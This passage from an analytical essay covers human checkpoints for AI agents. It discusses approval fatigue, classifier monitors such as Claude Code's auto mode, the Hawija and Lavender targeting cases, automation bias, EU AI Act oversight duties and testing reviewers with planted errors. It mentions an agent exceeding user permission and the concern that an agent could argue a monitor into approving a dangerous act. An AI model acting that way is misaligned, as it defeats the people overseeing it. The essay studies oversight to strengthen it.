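These savings may not carry over to everyday use. Every trial in the comparison contained an error, but at the model's success rates, about a third of such tasks would run without one, and extra checks would only add time. Today's agents also make fewer mistakes than the simulated one, which got 87.5% to 93% of steps right. The trials with participants compared the schedule only with a single check at the end, so they don't show that it beats a simple habit such as checking every five steps. In computer simulations, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than randomly placed checks at the best frequency, which suggests that the number of checks matters more than their positions when all the steps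 are alike.

The model's most serious omission is harm that redoing the work can't repair. Only time is counted, so an email to the wrong person counts only as the few seconds needed to correct it. A more reliable agent also gets fewer checks, even if one of its remaining errors would delete a company's records. For an agent that gets 99% of steps right, the only check in the 16-step task would come after any deletion. Zhou and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest adding money, emotional burden and risk to the model, along with mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions regardless of the agent's accuracy. Mandatory checkpoints are the safer choice, because a designer can easily give a rare disaster too little weight in the model.

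### A simplified spacing example

A simpler calculation shows how much the spacing matters. An agent takes 30 steps of 20 seconds each and has a 3% chance of making an error at each step. A check takes 15 seconds. If the check finds an error, the user spends 30 seconds dealing with it and the agent redoes half the steps since the last check, once. For a segment of *k* steps, the expected time in seconds is

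20k + 15 + (1 − 0.97ᵏ)(30 + 10k)

| Steps between checks | Number of checks | Expected time for the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1,086 seconds |
| 5 | 6 | 758 seconds |
| 10 | 3 | 747 seconds |
| 15 | 2 | 762 seconds |
| 30 | 1 | 813 seconds |

Checking every step is wasteful, but any spacing from 5 to 15 steps gives a total within about 2% of the best one in the table, so the designer can move checks around without adding much to the total. Suppose step 24 sends an email that nobody can take back. With checks after steps 10, 20 and 30, there is an 8.7% chance that the agent makes an error in steps 21 to 23 and sends the email before a reviewer can catch it. Moving the second check from step 20 to step 23 removes that risk, if the reviewer catches every error, and raises the expected time from 747 to 751 seconds. The extra time is worthwhile if a bad email would do as much harm as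 losing 40 seconds.

For small error rates, a rough formula gives the best spacing:

k ≈ √(2c ÷ qe)

where *c* is the time per check, *q* the error rate per step and *e* the time per step. In the example, that is √(30 ÷ 0.6), or about seven steps. Because of the square root, an agent has to become four times as reliable before the best spacing doubles. A designer who has only a rough estimate of the error rate can still choose a reasonable spacing.

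### What repeated approval does to attention

Both calculations assume that a person's thirtieth check is as good as their first, but evidence from coding agents suggests it is worse. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these prompts, and the company's newer *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them.

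The newer article also describes a more informative experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, here a language model that judges each command, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands it missed.

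The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may read more carefully when they could lose their own files. Anthropic also sells the automated alternative. But if the early figure is even roughly right, the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands before they had seen many prompts, so fatigue explains only part of the failure. Asking less often would help, but it wouldn't make those prompts good checks.

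Users seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them but only 3% of permission requests. Users probably reject some plans because they changed their minds rather than because the plan was wrong, but the rejections show that they are willing to refuse.

The way people supervise agents also changes with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of the agent's work. Many experienced users therefore seem to replace approval with watching and stepping in. This suits long runs of reversible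 work, but not actions that finish too quickly to interrupt.

People who review code written by agents show a similar trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenth of their reviews. The code changes hadn't become smaller, and approval of human-written code fell over the same period. Reviewers may have become careless, or they may have learned which agent-written changes are safe, and the approval rate alone doesn't show which.

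*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to the failure in 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the effect clear. The reports include only failures, so they can't show how often either kind of weak review is harmless.

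Adding checks can make a system less safe if reviewers tire. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who catches everything in the first 25 reviews and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system sent this reviewer all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions. This result follows from the assumed rate of fatigue, which Turan didn't measure in people, but it shows why a designer should limit the total number of requests as well as consider each one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents producing more than people can properly review, and warns that it can go unnoticed for a long time before it causes a failure.

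If agents ask for approval only before irreversible actions, they may not have to ask often. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent would interrupt its user about eight times in 1,000 actions. The figure is approximate because Claude classified the actions. About half of them came from software engineering, where much of the work is easy to undo, so an agent that answers customers' emails would have to ask far more often.

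### Rules for choosing when to ask

Even spacing works when the steps are alike. When they differ, the designer needs a rule for when the agent must stop.

| Rule | Example | Main advantage | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Ask before every payment | Anyone can predict and test it | It misses dangerous acts that nobody listed |
| Confidence threshold | Ask when the agent is less than 90% sure | It saves attention when the agent is usually right | Confident mistakes pass |
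| Cost and reversibility | Ask when an error could cost over €500 or nobody could undo it | It reserves attention for serious harm | The system may misjudge what the act will do |
| Second model | Ask when a classifier objects | It can take context into account | It may misread what the user allowed |

A fixed list of checkpoints is the easiest rule to enforce. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose writing human checkpoints into an application's specification so that the surrounding software enforces them whatever the agent decides. But users can undermine a list by adding broad exceptions. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let some commands skip approval. Many of these rules exempted any Python program, which can do almost anything.

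A threshold should reflect how much worse one error is than the other. Turan gives a weight of 50 to letting through an action that the system should have blocked, and a weight of 1 to asking an unnecessary question. With those weights, the system should ask whenever the chance that an action should be blocked is above 2%. A designer who used 50% because it sounds neutral would let through many actions that are too risky. The weights are a value judgement, like the officials' threshold in the benefits example. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and the cautious one called 45 of the 125 actions safe, while the pragmatic one called 87 safe.

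In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read and search files freely and edit files inside the project, where the user can usually reverse a change. A classifier screens most other actions. If it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way to continue, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system escalates to a person. In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded the user's permission. In most of the cases it missed, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

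A sensible order is to start with a fixed list of irreversible acts, then add a cost rule for acts whose consequences vary, such as payments. Confidence and classifiers can then set how often a human checks the rest. They may add a check before an irreversible act but shouldn't be able to remove one.

### A targeting design that adjusts the checks

In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College propose a more flexible rule for military targeting. They expect a large war to produce thousands of targets in a short time. If analysts have to recheck everything the AI detects, targets will wait in a queue and may move or attack first.

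Their controller uses two inputs, the AI's confidence in a detection and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with a dial. It then chooses how many stages people must verify:

- At maximum oversight, a person verifies the AI's output at every stage.
- At moderate oversight, the AI runs the earlier stages, but a person steps in if its confidence or its assessment of the risk to civilians and friendly forces fails a strict threshold.
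- At minimum oversight, the AI runs every stage except the last.

An officer always makes the final decision to authorise the strike.

The controller uses fuzzy logic, which lets a value belong partly to two categories, avoiding a sudden jump at a cutoff. In Lowrance and colleagues' example, a confidence of 66 out of 100 counts as half moderate and half high, while a risk tolerance of 33 counts as half low and half moderate. Each combination of a confidence category and a risk tolerance category has its own rule, so four of the nine rules apply, each with a weight of 0.25. Each rule sets a level of oversight from 0 (minimum) to 1 (maximum). If one of the four sets 1, two set 0.5 and one sets 0, the average is 0.5, or moderate oversight. An average below 0.25 means minimum oversight, and one above 0.75 means maximum.

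The design doesn't treat checks at different stages as interchangeable, and it makes the commander's attitude to risk explicit. But at minimum oversight it relies entirely on the final decision, where a false premise is hardest to see, as in Belgrade. A commander could also leave the dial at a setting that no longer suits the situation. A commander whose troops are about to be overrun in open country may reasonably accept more risk, but the same setting would be dangerous in a town the next day. An expiry time on the setting would reduce that danger.

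Lowrance and colleagues propose the controller but leave experiments for later. An agent's designer could borrow its separate settings for each stage and still require, at every level of oversight, a check of the evidence for decisive facts that could lead to irreversible harm.

### Why stated confidence can mislead

The targeting controller depends on a confidence score from an image classifier. The classifier's last step converts its raw results into scores that add up to 100% across the types of object it was trained to recognize. If those types are only tanks, trucks and missile launchers, the scores for a picture of a combine harvester must still add up to 100% across those three, and "tank" may come out at 90%. Lowrance and colleagues point out that classifiers tend to make mistakes when new pictures differ from their training data, for example when the training pictures show exposed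 targets in summer and the new ones show partly hidden targets in winter.

A high score can also reflect confidence about the wrong question. A classifier can correctly identify a large walled building in a picture even if, as in Minab, the building is now a school. An agent's confidence in an out-of-date record, such as the inventory entry for Atlas, can be just as misleading.

When a language model writes that it is 94% sure, it generates that number as text, and the number may not reflect how often it has been right. Designers can check this by grouping past decisions by stated confidence and comparing that confidence with the share of decisions in each group that were correct. But even accurate confidence doesn't make a threshold safe. If an agent makes 1,000 decisions with 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time, 50 are wrong, and all 50 pass a 90% threshold.

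An agent's explanations can mislead a reviewer too. Anthropic withholds Claude's messages from the auto mode classifier because Claude could use them to argue that a dangerous act was safe or that the user had already approved it. In tests, the classifier performed worse when it saw both those messages and the results of Claude's tools.

An agent's doubts are still somewhat informative. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments. Letting doubt trigger a question is therefore reasonable, but skipping a check needs stronger evidence from outside the agent, such as agreement between independent sources or a low error rate on similar work.

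### Relaxing approval as reliability is shown

Many developers now favour graduated autonomy, in which an agent is checked often at first and less often as its record improves. A designer could apply this to Zhou and colleagues' model by updating the estimate of the agent's success rate after each confirmed step. Suppose the designer starts with an estimate of 90% and gives it the weight of ten past steps, nine right and one wrong. After 40 more correct steps, the estimate is 49 out of 50, or 98%. With the times from the spacing example, the rough formula then gives a check about every nine steps, up from about every four.

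The record has to consist of results that somebody verified. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit rather than trust. If those approvals count as proof of reliability, careless reviewing will lead to even less reviewing. Somebody can avoid this by carefully checking a random sample of finished work and estimating reliability from the results.

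A short record also proves little about rare errors. After *n* verified tasks without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A hundred error-free tasks are consistent with an error rate of 3%, and lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000. Checking that many may be practical for sorting files, but not for an action the agent performs twice a month.

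An agent's track record should count only for the kind of work that produced it. An agent that has sorted 3,000 invoices correctly hasn't shown that it can pay them. The organisation should restore some of the earlier checks after a serious error, or when it introduces a new model or tool, which may make new mistakes. A good record can justify a shorter review of irreversible acts, but removing the checkpoint also requires evidence that the organisation could bear the loss if the next act were a mistake.

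## Giving the reviewer the means to say no

The caseworker in the benefits example was allowed to refuse, but had only two and a quarter minutes for each case and a screen that left out the conflicting addresses. Although the checkpoint came at a sensible stage, the wrong household could still lose its rent money. To refuse for a good reason, a reviewer needs the relevant information, time to examine it, the skill to understand it and the authority to act on it. A reviewer who lacks one of these will tend to approve whatever arrives, and the log will look the same as it would after a careful check.

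The Dutch officers who could have vetoed an air strike in June 2015 had the authority, but very little of the information.

### The veto over the Hawija strike

Around midnight on 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed warehouses in Hawija, Iraq, where the Islamic State (ISIS) was building car bombs. Explosives inside went off, destroying the surrounding industrial zone and part of the nearest residential area. At least 70 civilians died, according to the official Dutch inquiry, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), usually called the Sorgdrager Commission after its chair. PAX, a peace organisation that interviewed survivors, puts the count at 85 or more in *Committee Sorgdrager*.

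The United States led the coalition and controlled most of the intelligence behind its targets. The Netherlands kept an officer known as a red card holder at the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar. This officer could refuse a mission for Dutch aircraft if it would break the law of war or the Dutch rules of engagement. Two officers had this authority at the time of the Hawija strike.

Analysts at a US air base in Virginia had been studying the site since December 2014. In 13 sets of images taken up to April, they saw activity there only three times. The CIA confirmed the target from four human sources but pointed out that a residential neighbourhood was close enough to suffer damage. The first plan used five 500-pound bombs, and its estimated collateral damage exceeded the coalition's limit of zero expected civilian casualties. Planners switched to one 500-pound bomb and five lighter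 ones. The new estimate was no civilian casualties at night and one by day, the site's guard.

The proposal reached a coalition working group in Qatar on 28 May. The Dutch liaison officer and the two red card holders each later said that one of the others had attended. A second board considered the target the next day. Its slides recorded about six detections of home-made explosives but no quantities, and listed only the neighbouring warehouses as a collateral concern. The final weapons proposal was ready on 30 May, after some of the approval meetings had taken place.

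| Question about the target | What the Dutch officers could know |
|---|---|
| Did ISIS use the site to make car bombs? | They saw pictures and the coalition's conclusion, but had to trust the intelligence behind it |
| Did people live nearby? | Yes. The commission concluded that Dutch and US forces should have known that people lived as well as worked in the industrial zone |
| Were explosives stored there? | Yes, from the detections on the slides |
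| How much was there? | No. The commission concluded that the intelligence services had missed the large quantity |
| Was the damage estimate sound? | They knew the result. Before another strike, in October 2014, a Dutch officer in Qatar had no permission to see the calculation |
| Would a different hour be safer? | Yes, and they acted on it |

The red card holders asked the Americans to move the attack from 21:00 to just before midnight, when fewer people would be on the street. The commission called this careful, and the request was sensible given what the officers knew. But a later hour protects passers-by and does little for people asleep in houses that a much larger explosion can reach. The officers could improve the part of the plan they could see, but nobody had given them the number they needed to judge the main danger.

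The damage estimate did not supply that number either. The US method for such estimates leaves out secondary explosions because analysts can't predict them consistently. A letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2025), acknowledges that the coalition and the Netherlands knew of explosives at the site and the risk that they would go off. The coalition's commander had judged the likely size of that explosion from experience. A reviewer who saw "no civilian casualties expected at night" was therefore seeing an estimate that excluded harm from anything the bombs might set off.

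### What a better-equipped officer could have done

The red card holders had no intelligence officer or lawyer with them in Qatar, although the United States had told the Netherlands what staff it expected. No one had properly taught them to weigh intelligence from the Five Eyes, an alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand whose members share secrets that their other partners don't see. The commission concluded that the Dutch team could hardly assess American intelligence for itself. The ministry told parliament that the Netherlands could judge only in the last phases whether the right procedures had been followed.

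The problem was known well before the strike. An addendum by the same Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026) describes a memo of 31 October 2014 in which the director of Dutch military intelligence warned that staff at the coalition's headquarters couldn't see the underlying data. Building a stronger intelligence position would have taken dozens of extra posts, a few million euros and nine months to a year. The Netherlands had started flying that month. It could have joined later, or accepted fewer kinds of mission until the extra staff were in place, but the government wanted to take part quickly.

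It is much less certain that a full team would have prevented the deaths. As the ministry pointed out, the commission did not conclude that it would have. An intelligence officer who asked how much explosive the warehouses held would probably have learned that nobody knew. Given that answer, the six or so detections on the slides and the homes nearby, an officer with a veto could reasonably have refused until someone had estimated the worst plausible explosion.

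Refusing could also be dangerous. ISIS was using car bombs on cities and checkpoints, and the commission found that the American commander knowingly accepted a risk because he thought the factory so important. A Dutch refusal would have withdrawn the Dutch aircraft, but the coalition could presumably have given the target to another country. The veto wasn't worthless, but an officer deciding whether to use it needed to compare the danger of striking with the danger of refusing, without figures for either.

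The Netherlands strengthened its staff in Qatar from July 2015. When Dutch F-16s returned to the campaign in 2018, the approving officer worked with a team that included a pilot, a legal adviser and an intelligence officer. Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025) recommends that every country in a coalition have, at a minimum, people who can verify the intelligence they receive and a lawyer to advise whoever decides.

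Reviewers also need to find out how their approvals turned out, and the Dutch record on this was poor. According to Just Security, the commander of the Dutch detachment ticked "no" on the form that asked about suspected civilian harm because he had not seen "hard evidence". The ministry later told the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija that footage from the next morning no longer existed, then found it at an air base in March 2025. The footage clearly showed the destroyed neighbourhood. The commission kept its main conclusion about missing intelligence after watching it, but an organisation can't use evidence of a bad approval to improve later ones while that evidence is missing.

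Someone who reviews an agent's work can easily end up like the red card holders. Suppose a purchasing agent asks an outside service about a new supplier and gets back "low risk", with no records attached. The reviewer can reject the supplier but has no grounds to, and a colleague is waiting for the order. The company could pay for access to the records, or it could tell reviewers that "I can't see why this is low risk" is a sufficient reason to refuse. The second option costs almost nothing, and a similar rule could have helped the Dutch officers.

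### Twenty seconds for each target

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, which it described as an AI system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. The army approved wide use of the list after staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

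If these accounts are right, the lack of time was only part of the failure. Checking the target's sex can catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian whom the software has confused with a fighter. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake, and nearly all the men among them would have passed the check. Giving the officers two minutes for the same check would have changed little. They needed a question that could expose the known error, and the evidence to answer it.

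The Israeli military denied the account, saying that it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. Abraham's sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't check what each of them saw or how typical it was. The accounts differ on what the software is and what its users did. Records of how long each review took and how often analysts rejected a name could settle the second point, but they aren't public.

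A system can shape a decision even if the military describes it accurately. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, use the reported Israeli tools as a case study and dispute the common view that software that only supports decisions is harmless. They argue that such tools increasingly help to identify, select and nominate targets, which can reduce or remove human involvement in legally important decisions.

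An opinion essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) uses the same weakness to argue for relying less on final human approval. It imagines an operator who has been awake for 18 hours, is under fire, and has seconds to confirm what a system has already detected and classified. Like Santoro, the essay places human judgement in limits set beforehand, and it adds that the final approval may reassure the public without checking anything. This is a fair description of a bad review post but a weaker reason to give up the post, since many strikes allow more than a few seconds, as Hawija did.

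Witnesses raised similar doubts in the US Congress on 16 September 2026, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, as Oliverio reported. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), names the erosion of human control over life-and-death decisions as a concern and lists witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others. These critics and researchers offered a warning rather than measurements, but psychologists have been measuring the underlying problem for decades.

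### Four stages of automation

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out the standard model. It divides the work people hand to machines into four stages, which match quite closely the agent's steps of searching, interpreting, deciding and acting.

| Stage in the model | What the software does | In the benefits example |
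|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Collects and sorts data | Fetches claims and payroll records |
| Information analysis | Combines data and draws inferences | Matches wages to a claimant |
| Decision and action selection | Recommends or chooses a course | Proposes to stop a payment |
| Action implementation | Carries it out | Stops the payment |

A designer can automate each stage to a different level. For decisions, the model has ten levels. At the first, the computer gives no help. At the fourth, it suggests one option, and at the fifth it carries out that option if the person approves. At the sixth, the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. At the tenth, the computer decides and acts, ignoring the person. Most approval buttons for agents correspond to the fifth level, so a system with a human in the loop may already be halfway up the scale.

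Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose a level of automation first by its effects on people, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Designers would then consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong outcome. The researchers thought high levels of automation could suit low-risk decisions but risky ones called for lower levels.

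Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) tested part of this in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the systems by degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes over a later stage or does more within a stage. More automation improved performance while the system worked. When it failed, people who had relied on more automation tended to cope worse and to know less about what was going on. These problems were most likely to appear once automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action.

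A plausible reason is that people who receive analysed information still have to work out what to do, so they form their own view of the case. If they receive a recommendation instead, they can skip that work, which leaves them with nothing to compare the recommendation with when it is wrong.

For the benefits agency, this favours a screen that shows the two payroll records and marks the different tax numbers, but leaves the caseworker to decide whether to stop the payment without seeing a recommendation. Alternatively, the agent could hide its recommendation until the caseworker has entered a provisional answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested designs of this kind in 2021 and found that they reduced overreliance on AI more than simple explanations did, although participants liked the most effective designs least. An agency that asks its caseworkers which screen they prefer may therefore choose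 one that does less to reduce overreliance.

The boundary found by Onnasch and colleagues may be less clear for agents. The experiments they combined used older and mostly narrower automation, in which analysis might mean drawing a predicted path on a display. A language model's analysis can include choosing which records matter and explaining away conflicts between them, which is Davidovic's objection to agents that fuse intelligence. If the agent writes "this claimant has undeclared income", it leaves the reviewer only one obvious decision, even though it recommended nothing. A designer should classify a stage by how many reasonable decisions its output leaves open, whatever the stage is called.

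### What happens when the suggestion is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), cites an experiment published in the journal *Radiology* in 2023, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

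Radiologists at every level of experience got about 80% of the ratings right when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 46%. They all had the original images, so access to the raw evidence isn't enough if a suggested answer comes with it. The experiment does not measure how often real systems make wrong suggestions, and a radiologist treating an actual patient may look longer at the images.

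Detection rates vary widely across studies of people supervising AI agents. Only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command, and most participants in He and colleagues' study trusted the flawed plans. But the eight participants in Zhou and colleagues' study missed a mistake in only five of 40 trials.

Zhou's participants could compare a finished result with their request, whereas Anthropic's testers had to predict what a command would do. People probably detect errors far better when they can see the outcome next to the goal than when they have to imagine it. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove this, including who took part and how serious the errors were. A team could compare the two kinds of screen with its own reviewers with little effort. Meanwhile, it makes sense to show the effect of a command, such as "deletes 4,312 customer records", beside what the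 user asked for.

The effort of disagreeing matters too. Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in an annotation task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. People who were sceptical of AI detected errors better. The task had low stakes, but many workplaces also make disagreeing more work than agreeing, with one click to accept and a form to fill in to object.

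### What European rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses several of these concerns with legal requirements for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI that public authorities use to decide who receives or loses essential benefits, so the requirements would probably cover the housing agency's agent. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

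Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
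- intervene, or stop the system safely

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, at least two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties were due to apply to the uses listed in the Act, such as benefits and recruitment, from August 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. An agency that is setting up a review post has about a year before the first date.

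Article 14 sets no minimum review time or detection rate. The duty to "remain aware of automation bias" is particularly hard to enforce, since a radiologist can know about the bias and still follow a wrong suggestion. The duties to make overriding possible and to give reviewers authority are easier to inspect, because inspectors can check the software and job descriptions.

The EDPS applies a stricter test in a briefing that it does not present as a legal interpretation. It considers oversight effective only if it has a real, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. The briefing draws on Sterz and colleagues (2024), who set four conditions for an effective overseer: enough power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the job. Even with access to every document, a tired reviewer may lack self-control, and one whose bonus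 depends on speed may lack the right intentions.

The EDPS also rejects the assumption that a system will hand over control when it meets a case it cannot handle. A benefits system should detect conflicts between income records and a claimant's declaration, stop, and alert a person who has time to respond. The EDPS wants systems to give confidence scores and reasons. These help only if the scores match past accuracy and the reasons match how the system reached its result.

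The briefing illustrates a lack of authority with the algorithm that England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used for school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group couldn't change how the algorithm was applied. A reviewer who has the formal power to overrule a system may still be afraid to use it, in case the system later turns out to have been right. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS says the organisation should presume that the decision is automated and design the safeguards accordingly.

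### A checklist for a review post

A designer can judge a post by four conditions before anyone starts work in it.

| Condition | What to ask | The post fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Raw evidence | Can the reviewer open the records behind the conclusion, and do they know how to read them? | They see only a summary, a score or a recommendation |
| Enough minutes | How long does a careful review take, and how many cases arrive? | The cases need more time than the reviewer has |
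| A usable alternative | What can the reviewer do besides approve? | The only other choice is to stop everything |
| No penalty for refusing | What does a refusal cost the reviewer? | It takes much more work, hurts their targets or angers their manager |

Raw evidence has to include whatever could show the conclusion is wrong. For the caseworker, that means both women's full records. For the red card holders, it would have meant the quantity of explosives, or a statement that nobody knew it. If the reviewer can't interpret the evidence, someone who can should be available during the review, as the Dutch arranged in 2018.

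The designer should measure how long a review takes. Suppose an experienced caseworker needs six minutes to compare two records, read the notes on hardship and decide. A seven-and-a-half-hour day then allows at most 75 cases, without breaks. If 200 arrive, the agency needs at least three caseworkers or a way to send them fewer cases. If it told one caseworker to work faster instead, the agent would in effect be making the decisions again.

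A usable alternative lets the reviewer act on a doubt without proving it. The caseworker could keep the payment going for 30 days, ask the claimant for a payslip or pass the case to a specialist. Somebody must also be responsible for what happens next. If a held case returns the next morning with the same recommendation, the caseworker will learn to approve it.

Penalties for refusing are often small and unintended. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a ten-minute form, 20 refusals take 200 minutes. The agency could ask for a short reason in both cases, or have the agent prepare the paperwork for a refusal. It should exclude refusals from speed targets, and managers shouldn't treat a refusal as a mistake just because the agent turned out to be right. A reasonable doubt about a correct recommendation causes a short delay, and a reviewer whose manager punishes that will stop expressing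 doubts. Without this protection, the reviewer is in the moral crumple zone, with their name on decisions that they would have been penalized for refusing.

Meeting one of the four conditions doesn't make up for failing another. An expert who has all the records but only 30 seconds will miss the mismatch, and so will a novice who has an hour but only a one-line summary. If the agency can't meet all four conditions, it should follow the EDPS's presumption and treat the agent's decisions as automatic. It should then protect claimants in ways that don't depend on the caseworker, such as narrowing the agent's permissions or waiting longer before stopping any payment.

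## Testing a placement, with a worked example

Reviewers may still miss errors at a review post that meets all four conditions for a good one, so the designer has to test whether the checkpoint works. The rejection rate is the easiest figure to find because it is already in the log, but it proves very little on its own.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 payments in a month and 36 are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects those 36. A reviewer who rejects 36 payments at random will probably stop one or two of the bad ones and hold up about 35 good ones. Both have a rejection rate of 3.6%. A low rate can mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes, that an earlier check removed them, or that the reviewer isn't reading. A high rate can come from a careful reviewer or one who objects to everything. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends looking at the reasons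 for rejections and the time spent on reviews alongside the rejection rate, and examining individual cases more closely.

### Hits and false alarms

Two rates are more informative: the hit rate, which is the share of bad cases the reviewer stops, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of good cases they stop. Neither means much alone, since a reviewer who stops everything has a hit rate of 100%.

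Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, explain how researchers separate skill from suspicion. The usual measure is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve. A reviewer who stops 70% of bad payments and 10% of good ones scores 1.8. So does one who stops 84% and 20%, which means the second is more suspicious but no better at telling bad payments from good. The measure isn't perfect. When Sterchi and colleagues told 31 airport screeners to reject more readily, d′ fell, although the instruction shouldn't have changed their skill. A designer comparing checkpoints should therefore keep both original rates, which also feed directly into the calculation of costs.

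### Planting errors

Calculating a hit rate requires knowing which cases were bad, including those that every reviewer missed. Airports get this information by planting threats. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to an X-ray of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Screeners at the airport in this study caught 88% of these images. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners who fall below a minimum and let them return only after they pass a test.

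Planting also makes threats less rare. Screeners who almost never see a weapon become less inclined to report one, so they miss more. People who review a reliable agent rarely see errors either, and occasionally planting some may keep them looking.

But the fakes have to be realistic, because a screener who learns to recognise them can score well without getting better at finding weapons. Screeners rated 34% of a sample of 600 fake images as having a visual flaw or showing an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags.

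A tester should therefore plant an error at a particular stage and let it pass through the rest of the pipeline. To plant a search error in a payment, a tester can copy an old invoice, replace the supplier's record with an outdated one, and let the agent continue. The agent's summary will match the outdated record, as it would after a real error. If the tester only changed the account number on the final screen, it would not match the summary, and the reviewer could tell it was a test. The payment software must refuse to send a planted payment even if the reviewer approves it, and reviewers should learn the result straight away.

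The choice of planted errors also affects the score. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A payments test should therefore include a missing credit note as well as wrong amounts. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 29% of the smallest planted errors and 55% of the largest, so a test built from obvious errors will overstate how well a checkpoint works.

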